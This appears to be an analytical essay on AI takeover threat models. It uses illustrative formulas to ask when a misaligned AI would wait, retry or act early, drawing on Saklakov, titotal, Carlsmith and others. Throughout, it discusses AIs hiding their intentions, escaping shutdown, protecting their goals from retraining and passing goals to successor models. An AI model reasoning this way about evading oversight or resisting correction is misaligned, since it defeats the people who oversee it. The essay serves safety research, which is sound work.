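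The respondent's scenario gives a different reason to expect patience. He thought people would gradually eliminate the other kinds of failure until only the patient and treacherous kind remained. If so, developers who retrained or removed every AI that misbehaved too early would unintentionally select for the ones that waited, even if no AI had worked out a brilliant strategy of delay.

### Whether planning can produce near-certainty

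*Why I don’t believe in doom*, a 2022 forum post, argues that every plan to kill all humans quickly has many parts that can go wrong, and that an AI would see this. If it cared about its survival, it might drop the plan or wait, potentially for years. The post compares such a plan to trying to beat AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than any human, after giving it a twenty-stone head start. Even a player with unlimited computing power couldn't do it, because some positions can't be won however well one plays.

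A plan with many parts is a problem for an AI that wants near-certainty. If a plan has ten steps that must all work, and each independently has a 99% chance of working, the whole plan has about a 90% chance. For the plan to reach 99.99%, each step would need to be about 99.999% reliable. An AI relying only on trials would need about 300,000 successful trials in a row to be reasonably confident that even one step was that reliable.

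One commenter replied that an AI could devise a better version of the plan, with redundancies and fallbacks. This helps a lot if the failures are unrelated. Giving each step a backup that is also 99% reliable cuts its failure rate from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, and raises the whole plan's chance of success to about 99.9%. But backups often share assumptions with the original. If the AI has misjudged how governments behave in an emergency, ten plans based on that misjudgement could all fail together. More careful planning might never reveal the mistake, because it lies in the AI's beliefs about the world.

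The AI could look for such mistakes by running experiments, but these might expose its plan. Another commenter argued that an AI couldn't design a new pathogen without repeated real-world tests or simulations on an absurd scale. If it stole the computing power for the simulations, the owners would notice. If it tricked a laboratory into making the pathogen, the staff would probably realise what they were making. If each test had a 0.1% chance of exposing the plan, a hundred tests would carry a risk of nearly 10%, as large as the doubt that the AI was trying to remove.

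Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, examined how far intelligence can make up for slow experiments. He asked whether a superintelligence could gain dangerous new abilities within days or weeks, but his results also bear on how long a cautious one would have to wait. In his simulations, an agent improves its abilities by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent is more likely to pick the best available hypothesis rather than a random one, but intelligence doesn't affect how long a test takes.

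If b is the agent's intelligence on a scale from 0 to 1, and r is the share of available hypotheses that would be useful, the chance that its next pick is useful is

b + (1 − b)r.

Luuk set b at 0.1 for an ordinary agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If a tenth of the hypotheses are useful, their chances of picking a useful one are 19% and 91%, so the superintelligent agent finds useful hypotheses 4.8 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, its advantage approaches a limit of nine times. In the simulations, the superintelligent agent finished 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary one when there were no useless hypotheses to avoid, and up to 8.9 times as fast when nine in ten were useless and each test was slow.

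Even a perfect searcher needed 902 units of time when the tests were physical and 9.4 when they were digital. Both searches took about nine tests' worth of time, and the gap comes from Luuk's assumption that a physical test takes a hundred times as long as a digital one. If one unit is a day, the physical search takes about two and a half years and the digital one less than ten days. Compulsory approval delays also hurt intelligent agents disproportionately, because they had little wasted effort to cut. In the digital case, the delays reduced the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

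These figures illustrate Luuk's assumptions and can't be used to estimate how long a real AI would need. The gap between the physical and digital searches comes almost entirely from the assumed length of a test, and the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone. Bostrom has argued that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk replies that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but only detected it in 2012, and that a prediction becomes knowledge when someone confirms it. An AI could act without knowledge in that strict sense if it were 95% confident in a prediction. Luuk's reply is stronger against an AI that demands 99.99% confidence, because that AI would want the confirmation.

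So doubts about what thought can achieve may favor waiting or acting sooner, depending on the AI's plan. An AI that needed physical tests might wait for years, as Yampolskiy expects. An AI with an entirely digital plan could rehearse on copies of the relevant software and be ready much sooner, as Luuk acknowledges. And if some doubts can't be removed without exposing the plan, an AI that waited for near-certainty would never act, so one that reasoned well would accept lower odds of success.

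The AI might learn a lot without running any suspicious tests. If humans used it to manage a power grid, it would see how the grid fails and how fast engineers respond. If it handled logistics for an army, it would learn which units depend on which supplies. Yampolskiy's third premise therefore matters more, since an AI in a trusted role could gather evidence through its ordinary work. But it still couldn't rehearse how people would react to discovering that it had turned against them.

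### The most overconfident AI may go first

When several oil companies bid for the same drilling site, the winner is often the one that most overestimated how much oil is there. Economists call this the winner's curse. Something similar could happen with AIs, because the first to attempt a takeover will tend to be the one that most overrates its chances. An AI that misjudges itself that badly is probably less capable in other ways too. Early attempts would then be more likely to fail than the comparison with a mutiny suggests, even if most AIs were patient.

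Requiring near-certainty would keep an AI from acting when it has doubts, but not when it is mistakenly confident. Suppose a hundred differently trained AIs each have a 50% chance of taking over, and each would act only if it believed its chance was 99%. If each has a 1% risk of wrongly believing this, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them makes an attempt. That AI would think it was almost certain to win, though its real chance would still be 50%.

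The winner's curse depends on AIs making different errors. If Hubinger is right that most will be near-copies, there may be only one estimate, which could be too high or too low. A clever AI could also allow for the curse, as experienced bidders do by bidding less than they think a site is worth. It would reason that if it is the first to conclude that the time is right, it has probably made a mistake, and so it would wait even longer.

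One reply to the winner's curse is that the companies building AIs are making a moderate effort to stop their systems from attempting a takeover. Suppose an AI keeps trying without considering its odds, while its abilities grow and the company's ability to stop it slowly declines. The better the company is at stopping it, the later the first attempt will get through, and by then the AI may already be strong enough to win. An AI that does consider its odds would wait even longer, because it has more to fear from detection.

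This shows that the first successful attempt to get past a company's defences need not be weak. But the company would already have blocked a series of attempts, and each could be a warning shot if staff recognised what they had stopped. The reply is therefore strongest when the AI hides its intentions from the start, which again raises the question of whether AIs will be good at deception and self-assessment early enough.

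### What a patient AI does in the meantime

All these writers expect the AI to spend the delay preparing. *The Rational King*, another forum post, argues that if stealth is the best strategy, outsiders would see no sign of successful preparation. The world would run a little more smoothly while the AI became a little harder to turn off.

A quiet period is therefore as uninformative as a record of good conduct. It can't rule out a patient hostile AI, but it isn't evidence of one either. To find one, people would have to look for its preparations, such as unexplained access to computers or money. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, experts disagree about whether we would detect a misaligned AI before it was in control.

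An AI that waits is less reassuring than one too paralyzed to act, because it becomes more dangerous with each year that it successfully waits. The delay could still be valuable. *Why I don’t believe in doom* argues that two years instead of two weeks would matter a great deal, because people could use the time to build other AIs and have them work on safety. One commenter replied that making an AI safe may be much harder than devising a reliable plan to kill everyone, in which case the hostile AI would finish first. The post's author denied that anyone had shown safety to be the harder problem.

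## The view that repeated attempts make one failure unimportant

The case for waiting until success is nearly certain assumes that an AI gets only one chance. Human conspirators usually get only one, because a failed coup ends in prison or death. But a superintelligence might run many copies of itself, work on several plans at once and have far greater resources than the people trying to stop it, so it wouldn't need any particular plan to work.

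The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, argues briefly in *The Problem* that a superintelligence could, if it needed to, attempt many approaches to a takeover at once, and only one would have to succeed. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, estimates how many copies of an AI there might be. It uses an older forecast in which the first AI with roughly human abilities arrives around 2036. The computing power used to train this AI could then run several hundred million copies of it, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, for about a year. If the copies are interchangeable, losing some in a failed attempt might be only a minor setback.

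### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose a thief walks down a street trying car doors. One car in ten is unlocked, and nobody notices him. The chance that he has found only locked cars after trying n of them is 0.9ⁿ. After 22 cars this is just under 10%, so he has about a 90% chance of having found an open one. In the same way, an AI would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts, and a 99.99% chance in 88, if each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success and failing did it no harm. (These odds, like the others worked out below, are only illustrations.) An AI that refused to make any attempt without being nearly certain of success would be like a thief who won't touch a door until he is sure it is open.

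The thief has to be more careful if a locked car might set off an alarm. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and s the chance that a failure is survivable, meaning that it leaves the AI able to try again. The AI keeps trying until it either wins or has a failure it can't survive. If p and s never change, its eventual chance of success, V, is given by

V = p + (1 − p)sV,

because the AI either succeeds now or has to fail, survive and start again from the same position. Solving for V gives

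V = p / (1 − (1 − p)s).

| Chance of surviving a failure (s) | Eventual chance of success if each attempt has a 10% chance | Eventual chance of success if each attempt has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 18% | 94.7% |
| 90% | 53% | 98.9% |
| 99% | 92% | 99.9% |

Even if the AI survives nine failures in ten, its eventual chance of winning is only 53%. Each attempt has a 10% chance of winning, a 9% chance of final defeat and an 81% chance of leading to another attempt. Another attempt puts the AI back where it started, so its eventual chance is 10 out of 19. To reach 90%, it would have to survive about 80 out of every 81 failures. Retries can therefore rescue a poor plan only if the AI can survive almost every failure, which depends largely on how people respond.

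Retries matter to the AI with the 90% plan because they reduce how much it gains from further planning. If it has only one attempt, improving the plan from 90% to 99% raises its chance of success by nine percentage points. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each failure and trying again, the same improvement raises its eventual chance of success from 98.9% to 99.9%, or one point. The planning is then worth about a ninth as much, but waiting is as dangerous as before, so an AI that expects to survive its failures should stop deliberating sooner. If failure did it no harm, it would have no reason to wait, because it could make an attempt today and keep improving its plans.

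The formula leaves out what the AI could get without an attempt, for example by bargaining, so we can't tell from V alone whether it would try. It also assumes that later attempts are as promising as the first. If people become more watchful and each failure halves the AI's chance of success on the next attempt, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of ever succeeding is only about 19%, even if it survives every failure and never stops trying.

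### Attempts that fail for the same reason

The thief's 90% also depends on the cars being independent. Suppose that every car locks itself on half of all streets, and one car in five is open on the other half. The thief doesn't know which kind of street he is on. The first door he tries still has a 10% chance of being open, but trying 22 doors gives him a chance of just under 50%. Even trying a thousand wouldn't raise his chance above 50%, because every car is locked on half of the streets.

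An AI is in the same position if there is a 50% chance that a shared error, such as a wrong belief about governments, makes all its plans fail. If each attempt would otherwise succeed 20% of the time, its average chance per attempt is 10%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts is just under 50%. More attempts can't raise that chance above 50%, even if the AI survives every failure.

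*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves a general version of this for language models that answer the same question many times. The chance that at least one answer is right rises with the number of answers, but levels off at the share of questions that the model can ever get right. The paper also proves that the usual formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, gives only an upper limit when the attempts share an unknown chance of success. The proofs don't depend on the attempts being answers to questions, so they apply equally to the thief and the AI.

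A problem shared by all the attempts can cause trouble even if it doesn't make them all fail. An AI might know that a takeover is possible but be unsure how hard it is. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in language models' repeated attempts at mathematics problems, and in repeated attempts to get past models' safety training. The failure rate on any single problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over many problems usually fell much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. Attempts on the easy problems soon succeeded, so after many attempts almost all the remaining failures came from the hardest ones.

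Suppose the AI thinks its chance of success on each attempt could be anything from 0% to 100%, with low values more likely and an average of 10%. If it represents this uncertainty with a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9, the chance that its first n attempts all fail is 9/(n + 9). The table compares this AI with one that knows its attempts are independent and one that might have made an error that affects all its attempts. All three can survive any number of failures.

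| Number of attempts | Independent attempts, 10% each | Unknown difficulty, averaging 10% | 50% chance of a shared error, otherwise 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 53% | 45% |
| 22 | 90% | 71% | just under 50% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 92% | just under 50% |

Each of these AIs gives its first attempt the same 10% chance, so we can't judge the value of retries from that figure alone. Trying again can overcome doubts that are mostly about luck, but it may achieve very little if the AI doubts whether it has understood the world correctly. An AI that might have made an error common to all its attempts should also lose confidence as it fails. After 11 failures in a row, it should think there is a 92% chance that it has made such an error and less than a 2% chance that the next attempt will work.

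However, a failure can also help the AI learn what it got wrong. Suppose each failure gives the AI a 10% chance of finding and correcting the error its attempts share. Its chance of success within 22 attempts then returns to about 90%, the same as for independent attempts. This answers the objection from shared errors well, but only if the attempts come one after another. An AI that launched everything at once, as MIRI imagines, would give people no time to react between attempts, but it couldn't use one plan's failure to correct the others. Spacing the attempts out would allow such corrections but would also give its opponents time to learn.

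Simultaneous attempts are also easier to discover, because the AI has to prepare more plans. Suppose it prepares a number of independent plans and launches them together. Each has a 10% chance of working and a 5% chance of being noticed during preparation, and if people notice one, they stop them all. The AI's chance of success is highest with 11 plans, at about 39%. With 22 plans it falls to 29%, because people will probably notice at least one plan before the launch.

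Having many plans is also different from having many attempts. Bay and Yearick distinguish between a language model producing a correct answer in one of its samples and a system choosing that answer. Without a reliable way to check the answers, the system might choose the most common one. If that answer is wrong, more samples make the system more likely to choose it. Similarly, if an AI has only one attempt, thinking of a hundred plans doesn't help if one would succeed but the AI can't tell which. It could find out by trying them all, but only if it could survive the failures.

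The AI could practise instead, but repeated practice against one opponent has limited value. Bay and Yearick calculate how much related trials reveal about an average success rate, compared with independent trials. If an AI can't beat half of its possible opponents, and beats each of the others 20% of the time, it learns only as much about its average chances from 22 practice runs against a single opponent as from 6.6 runs against different ones. No number of runs against that opponent would teach it more about those chances than nine runs against different opponents. Practice of this kind could make an AI very good at judging one situation without teaching it much about the situation it will actually face.

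### Who gets the second chance

A later attempt is a retry for an AI only if whoever makes it shares a goal with that AI. Bostrom's AI, which accepts termination because a similar system will replace it, can count on its successor to share its goal. But exact copies might each want power for themselves, like the clones of a psychopathic egoist in Carlsmith's *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025). For a selfish copy, s is the chance that this particular copy survives, no matter how many others are still running.

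Some arguments about repeated attempts concern the danger to humanity, not the choice facing any one AI. PauseAI's *Why an AI takeover could be very likely* argues that not every instance of a superintelligence needs to attempt a takeover, because "it only has to happen once". Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, argues that there are many separate paths to catastrophe, any one of which would be enough. Both give people good reason to worry about small risks that add up, but neither shows that an AI would think a small chance of success was good enough.

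Suppose 22 AIs with unrelated goals each make one attempt, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working. There is about a 90% chance that one of them takes over. But if they go in random order and the first to succeed shuts out the rest, each AI has only about a 4% chance of taking over. An AI that wouldn't accept 10% odds on its own has no reason to accept 4% because AIs with other goals are also trying. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many AIs, none of which expects a second try, turn on humanity despite poor odds because each thinks its chances would be even worse if it didn't.

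Other AIs' failures can also make an AI's own position worse. titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, names this problem after a video-game player who gets his team killed by charging at the monsters while they are still planning. In titotal's simple simulation, a thousand hostile AIs each estimate how long they need to prepare. They actually need ten years, and their estimates average ten years with a standard deviation of two. The AI with the shortest estimate attacks first, usually after about four years, which is an example of the winner's curse. If humans respond with a crackdown, the other 999 may lose opportunities they were waiting to use.

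The simulation assumes that the AIs don't coordinate, and its result depends on how many there are. With only three AIs, the first attack has a reasonable chance of coming on time. Near-identical copies would avoid the problem. An AI with many copies has more allies who could continue after its failure, but less reason to think that they would succeed where it failed. The members of a more varied group are less likely to repeat the same mistake, but also less likely to share a goal.

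### Better odds or more attempts

Writers on AI takeover often confuse having overwhelming resources with having many attempts when they say that a superintelligence could tolerate failure. Overwhelming resources raise the chance that each attempt works, while retries make a low chance acceptable. An international footballer taking a penalty against a child hardly ever needs a second kick, but a beginner facing a professional goalkeeper might need twenty.

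A million AI copies might make separate takeover attempts, or they might all contribute to one. Karnofsky expects something closer to the latter. He compares the AIs to a population that mostly avoids isolated, doomed attacks on its government until it can band together and have a real chance of winning. For these AIs, having more copies is a reason to expect a stronger attempt rather than a series of weak ones.

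Carlsmith describes a superintelligence that can take over the world extremely easily and in a very wide variety of ways. It wouldn't need to think much about how bad failure would be, because it would almost certainly succeed. If it objected to some methods, it could probably find others it accepted. Like Bostrom's AI with its one paperclip, it would attempt a takeover for even a small benefit.

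In a footnote, Carlsmith distinguishes the high chance of success in this case, which is what makes failure irrelevant, from the variety of methods, which lets the AI avoid anything it objects to. He expects the two to go together, since a takeover that is easy can probably overcome many different obstacles. But an AI can have one without the other. It has little need to worry about failing if its only method has a 99.99% chance of success, but should worry a great deal if it has a thousand methods that all depend on the same false belief.

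Neither feature involves trying again. An AI in Carlsmith's extreme case can ignore the possibility of failure, even if a single failure would be fatal, because failure is so unlikely. In Saklakov's equations every confrontation succeeds, so a second attempt never comes up.

In a discussion under *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, one participant responded to the objection that a real takeover would be risky and take a lot of the AI's resources. They replied that the argument already accounts for this, because it applies only to AIs that can take over very easily and with a very high chance of success. This is a fair defence of the argument's logic, but it narrows the argument's scope. If the risks and the resources needed are substantial, the argument doesn't apply, and we still have to ask what the AI would gain and lose.

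MIRI's argument also relies much more on resources than on retries. MIRI pictures a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal human speed and make about two hundred years of scientific progress every week. Physical tests would slow them down, but MIRI thinks they could manage with few tests by planning as carefully as the designers of space probes. It expects such an AI to hide its abilities until it can strike decisively. The AI could attempt many approaches at once as a backup, but it has no obvious reason to launch a plan with a 10% chance of success.

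If an AI has this much power, its attitude to risk makes almost no difference to when it acts. Suppose its best plan has a 99.99% chance of success today. An AI that demands near-certainty can go ahead, and so can one that would accept a 10% chance. An observer couldn't tell from the attempt which kind of AI had made it. Overwhelming superiority is therefore a good reason to expect a superintelligence to act without a long delay, but it isn't evidence that the AI would accept a substantial risk of failure. The AI with the 90% plan is less powerful, so it matters to that AI whether it could try again.

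Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI abilities grow extremely fast. Slightly weaker AIs would already be at work by then, some of them improving the security around the new one, and competing projects might be close behind. He takes these points seriously, although his best guess is that even a minimal superintelligence could easily break through the best containment available when he wrote. After escaping, it would still have to carry out the rest of the takeover, and its success might be far from certain.

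The two reasons for not fearing failure also lead to different predictions about what people would see. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots" and predicts that any AI disaster clear enough to serve as a warning will come from a much less capable system. This fits an AI that acts only once it has overwhelming resources. But if each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an AI has a 90% chance of failing the first time, and if it can keep trying, it will fail nine times on average before it succeeds. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to rely on retries should therefore expect it to fail first, probably more than once, although people might not recognise the failures as takeover attempts.

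## The view that it would act early because time is against it

An AI that gets only one attempt may act despite poor odds if it is about to lose the opportunity. Suppose an army officer planning a coup wants six regiments on his side and has three. If he learns that the ministry will send him abroad next month, he may move with the three he has, because he will lose them when he leaves.

A misaligned AI could face several deadlines of this kind. Its developers may retrain it and change its goal, or replace it with a newer model. Other AIs with different goals may take control first. Current systems sometimes react to the first two threats. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a language model in a 2024 experiment strategically changed its behaviour when it believed its developer might retrain it. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) cites tests in which AI agents acted against their company's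 interests when they faced replacement. Researchers contrived these situations, so the results are weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

### Retraining and replacement

One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, applied the argument to a hypothetical AI that is still in training, understands its situation and has a random goal that means nothing to people. Humans wouldn't care if training replaced this goal with another meaningless one. To the AI, the change could be as bad as deletion, because nobody would then be pursuing its present goal.

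Training might not change the goal. An AI that plays along with its trainers gets high scores whatever it secretly wants, so training puts no particular pressure on its secret goal to change. The contributor replied that nothing in training would particularly preserve the goal either, and that it might change as a side effect of other changes. The AI could try to protect the goal by manipulating its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking, but this may be extremely difficult.

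A superintelligence could probably find a way to protect its goal from retraining. However, the contributor was writing about the least capable AI that could attempt a takeover with some hope of success, and thought it might be worse than humans at many tasks. If AIs become able to attempt a takeover before they can protect their goals, the first attempt will be hurried and badly prepared. The prospect of retraining therefore gives an AI that is only just able to attempt a takeover more reason to hurry than it gives a superintelligence.

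Replacement is harder for an AI to prevent. A company might drop a model because a competitor has released a better one, or because the board has fired the chief executive. The contributor guessed that such events pose a smaller yearly risk than retraining. But these events would still limit how long even an AI with a secure goal could wait for the last few percentage points of certainty.

### Goal decay against rising odds

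The contributor expected the AI to weigh how fast its goal drifts against how fast its odds improve. Suppose its chance of a successful takeover is 40% today and would be 60%, 75%, 85%, 90% and 92% after one, two, three, four and five years. (The numbers in this and later examples are only illustrations.) Suppose also that, because its goal drifts, a victory keeps only 85% of its value for each year of delay, judged by the goal the AI has now. Waiting two years then gives it 75% × 0.85², or about 54% of what a certain victory today would be worth. Acting now gives it 40%, and waiting four years gives it 47%.

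| Value a victory keeps per year of delay | Best time to act | Odds when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | After 4 years | 90% |
| 85% | After 2 years | 75% |
| 50% | Now | 40% |

In all three cases the AI has the same abilities and prospects. It accepts much worse odds in the last case only because it expects to care about something quite different in a year.

Goal decay also makes it hard for the AI to keep to its own timetable. The contributor compared this to a thought experiment in which Gandhi changes by small steps into someone willing to murder. Once he is halfway there, the rest of the change looks small to him. An AI that plans to wait two years may find after one year that its goal has changed slightly, and that a little more drift seems acceptable when judged by the new goal. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to act sooner, or to find a way to bind its later self.

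This calculation requires the AI to think quite clearly about its own future, and commenters disagreed about whether it would. One expected some AIs to break out early whether or not that was rational, and others to wait too long. Another thought that any system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would be quite rational, although weaker AIs might act recklessly before then. The first commenter agreed that such a system would be rational in its general understanding of the world, but not necessarily about its own values and future selves, because training might never have selected for good judgement about those.

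The first commenter draws a good distinction. Developers test an AI on millions of programming problems, but hardly ever on how much it should sacrifice to keep its present goal. An AI could therefore plan a cyberattack brilliantly and still have no consistent view on whether next year's version of itself is an ally.

Another commenter rejected the premise, arguing that AIs are very unlikely to have fixed goals and so unlikely to rebel to protect them. If that is right, the prospect of retraining gives an AI no reason to act early. But the same commenter pointed out that AIs without fixed goals would also be unlikely to behave single-mindedly, for example by turning the universe into paperclips, so the objection weakens the case for any takeover, not just an early one.

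An AI with no settled goal might still resist change. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagines an AI that doesn't yet know what it values but expects to do better by avoiding modification and seeking more freedom and resources. People often do this, for example when they save money without knowing what it is for. He also considers an AI that cares about its own survival regardless of what it will want later. Such an AI could accept retraining but would still have a reason to fear deletion. Carlsmith regards both ideas as speculative, partly because they rely so heavily on human psychology.

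### More rivals every year

titotal, who argued that faulty AIs might attack prematurely, has also modelled a reason for a well-informed AI to attack early. The model assumes that almost every advanced AI wants to use the whole world for its own goal. One that wants paperclips and one that wants pencils are then enemies, and both are enemies of humanity. Even a new version of the same software may be an enemy. If the old version wants blue paperclips and an update makes the new one want red ones, the old version gets nothing when the new one wins.

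An AI in this position has to defeat humanity and then the other AIs. In the simplest form of the model, every AI has an equal chance of winning the final struggle, so

overall chance of success = chance of beating humanity ÷ number of competing AIs.

Suppose the AI starts alone with a 1% chance of beating humanity, that this chance doubles every year until it reaches 100%, and that the number of AIs, including this one, grows by half every year. The last column of the table swaps the two growth rates.

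| Years waited | Chance of beating humanity | Number of AIs | Overall chance | Overall chance with the rates swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 8% | 3.4 | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 6.6 | 100% | 14.8 | 6.8% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 100% | 57.7 | 1.7% | 0.06% |

With the original rates, the AI should wait about 6.6 years and then attack. Its overall chance of success grows by a third each year until it is certain to beat humanity. After that, waiting only lets new rivals cut its overall chance by a third each year. With the rates swapped, its overall chance falls from the start, so it should attack immediately even though it will probably fail.

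An AI under this kind of pressure may also prefer a fast, risky plan to a slow, safe one. titotal found that a plan whose chance of beating humanity never exceeds 50% can be better than one that eventually reaches 100%, if it is ready much sooner. With the original rates, a 50% plan that is ready after three years gives the AI a 14.8% overall chance of success, more than twice its chance if it waits for a plan that is certain to work. The number of AIs doubles roughly every 1.7 years, so a plan with half the chance of beating humanity is the better choice if it is ready more than 1.7 years sooner.

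titotal concluded that weak AIs are the most likely to gamble. In this model, weakness means slow improvement. With the rates swapped, an AI that starts with a 10% chance should attack at once, and so should one that starts with a 0.001% chance, because in both cases its rivals are multiplying faster than its odds are improving. A stream of doomed attacks like these could give people many warning shots.

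The AI might be able to slow its rivals down. titotal suggested that it could provoke another AI into a moderately destructive attack, so that people became wary of building more. Suppose that, with the rates swapped, the AI manages this after three years. It halves its own chance of beating humanity, but the number of AIs then grows by only 20% a year. Its overall chance eventually rises to about 2%, twice what it would get by attacking at the start, though it has to wait about thirteen years in all. If the slowdown comes after six years, its overall chance never gets back to 1%, even if the slowdown doesn't reduce its chance of beating humanity.

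The model depends heavily on its two growth rates, which titotal chose for illustration. If building an advanced AI takes an enormous facility, rivals may appear so slowly that they hardly matter. If one AI improves from harmless to overwhelming in a few months, it may win before it has any rivals. titotal thinks rivals would multiply faster than an AI's odds of success improve, because world takeover is very hard and early advanced AIs will be quite stupid. titotal says this is probably a minority view among people who work on AI safety.

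Dividing by the number of AIs is also questionable. An AI that defeats humanity might gain enough weapons and computers to defeat its rivals at the same time, in which case their number would matter much less. titotal argued that the other AIs would see this coming and help humanity stop whichever AI was closest to winning.

### Confronting now or never

Saklakov's model leads to a similar conclusion, though it includes no rivals. In it, an AI confronts humans either now or never. The AI receives a reward r in each period it keeps running, and in each period there is a chance p that humans shut it down for good. Its discount factor, γ, measures how much it cares about later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward in the next period is worth 99% as much to the AI as the same reward now.

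If the AI cooperates forever, the expected value of its rewards is

r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

If it confronts the humans, it pays a one-time cost C and then receives its rewards from the next period onwards, with no further risk of shutdown. The value of confronting is

γr / (1 − γ) − C.

With γ = 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 1% per period, cooperation is worth 50.25 periods' rewards to the AI, and confrontation is worth 99 minus whatever the AI loses by confronting. It should therefore confront if that loss is less than 48.75 periods' rewards. A less patient AI, with γ = 0.9, would confront only if the loss were less than about 3.74, even if the shutdown risk were 10%. One with γ = 0.5 wouldn't confront even if it lost nothing by doing so and had a 50% chance of being shut down each period, because it cares too little about future rewards.

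In Saklakov's model, the AI is already certain to win, so long-term goals give it a reason to act at once. Yampolskiy treats such goals as a reason to wait, because his AI grows stronger with time.

Saklakov doesn't model failed takeovers, but a small extension can. Let q be the chance that a confrontation succeeds, let failure be worth nothing to the AI, and set the cost to zero. The AI then prefers confronting now to cooperating forever if

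q × γ / (1 − γ) > 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

| Shutdown risk per period | Break-even odds when γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 51% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

At a 1% shutdown risk, cooperation is worth about half as much as guaranteed freedom, so the AI needs about a 51% chance of success to act. At a 10% risk, it expects humans to shut it down so soon that a 9% chance is enough. More patience also lowers the chance it needs, which falls to about 9% at a 1% risk if γ is 0.999 instead of 0.99.

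These figures compare acting now with never acting, so an AI whose odds are above break-even might still do better by waiting. At a 1% shutdown risk, the AI with the 90% plan is well above break-even, but it should still wait one more period if doing so would raise its odds above about 90.8%. At a 10% shutdown risk, it should wait only if one more period would raise them above about 99.9%. When waiting is riskier, an AI therefore has more reason to accept poor odds and less reason to delay to improve good ones.

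Both the original model and the extension assume that the AI gets the same reward per period whether or not it is free. This assumption probably understates how much an ambitious AI would gain by taking over, since it could use far more resources afterwards. An AI that expected such gains would have lower break-even odds than those in the table.

### Fear on both sides

The shutdown risk in these examples is fixed, but people would change it depending on what they believed about the AI. Saklakov also considers a game in which humans choose whether to trust the AI or shut it down first, while the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI would lose nothing by fighting, humans who know this have a reason to shut it down first, and the AI has no reason to wait for them to do so. Peace is stable only if the AI would do worse by fighting. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an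 AI Race* also describes a security dilemma, in which humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to try to shut it down.

The extended model illustrates how strong this effect could be. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning and humans have a 1% chance per period of shutting it down. The break-even chance of winning is 51%, so the AI does better by cooperating than by attacking now. Then it makes a suspicious mistake, and the shutdown risk rises to 10% per period. The break-even point falls to 9%, so the AI should now attack, even though its chance of winning is still 30%. Extra vigilance would prevent this only if it also reduced the AI's chance of winning to below 9%.

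In the game, each side knows the other's incentives. That is a strong assumption, especially as Saklakov also argues that checking an advanced AI's incentives could be computationally intractable. Without this knowledge, humans might attack an AI that did not intend to fight, or trust one that was about to attack. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) identifies such failures of information as one likely cause of conflict between humans and AIs.

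Goldstein's other main cause is that neither side may be able to make a credible promise, particularly if AI abilities increase in sudden jumps. An AI might honestly promise today to leave humans in control, but humans would know that it could break the promise next year, once it was much stronger. That gives them a reason to act while they still can, which gives the AI a deadline. Goldstein proposes, among other things, capping improvements in AI capabilities so that the balance of power shifts less abruptly.

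An AI that expects to be shut down could also try to escape instead of attempting a takeover. In AI Futures Project's story, Agent-4 knows that its company may discover its misalignment. When researchers circulate a memo about its behaviour, it uses its role in securing the company's computers to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and hides the evidence. The copy gives Agent-4 access to computing power and a possible ally, and the original can deny having done anything. Later, when the US government orders its shutdown, copies survive elsewhere.

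The story is fiction, but it shows a gap in the argument for early takeover attempts. A deadline gives an AI a reason to act early, but the best action may be to remove the deadline. Escaping is probably much easier than defeating humanity, and an AI that has escaped can go back to waiting. The argument for an early attempt is therefore strongest when the AI can't escape, or when the deadline comes from rivals who would still be a threat after it escaped.

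### Leaving the job to a successor

As Hubinger pointed out, replacement is less of a threat to an AI whose successor will have the same goals. Carlsmith tests this idea with an example about three generations of OpenAI's models. GPT-6 has a secret goal of creating a certain data structure but can't escape. GPT-7 follows a year later, then GPT-8, which will be able to escape. Keeping its goal through its own training helps GPT-6 only if GPT-8 has a similar goal. GPT-6 would have to influence GPT-7's training without anyone noticing, and GPT-7 would have to do the same for GPT-8.

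Each generation may fail to pass the goal on to the next. Suppose, unlike in Carlsmith's example, that GPT-6 has a 10% chance of taking over by itself, while GPT-8 will have a 90% chance. If each generation has a 50% chance of passing on the goal, GPT-8 has a 25% chance of inheriting it. Waiting then gives a 22.5% chance of a takeover that serves the goal, so GPT-6 should wait. If each generation has only a 30% chance of passing on the goal, that figure falls to about 8%, and GPT-6 should make its own attempt.

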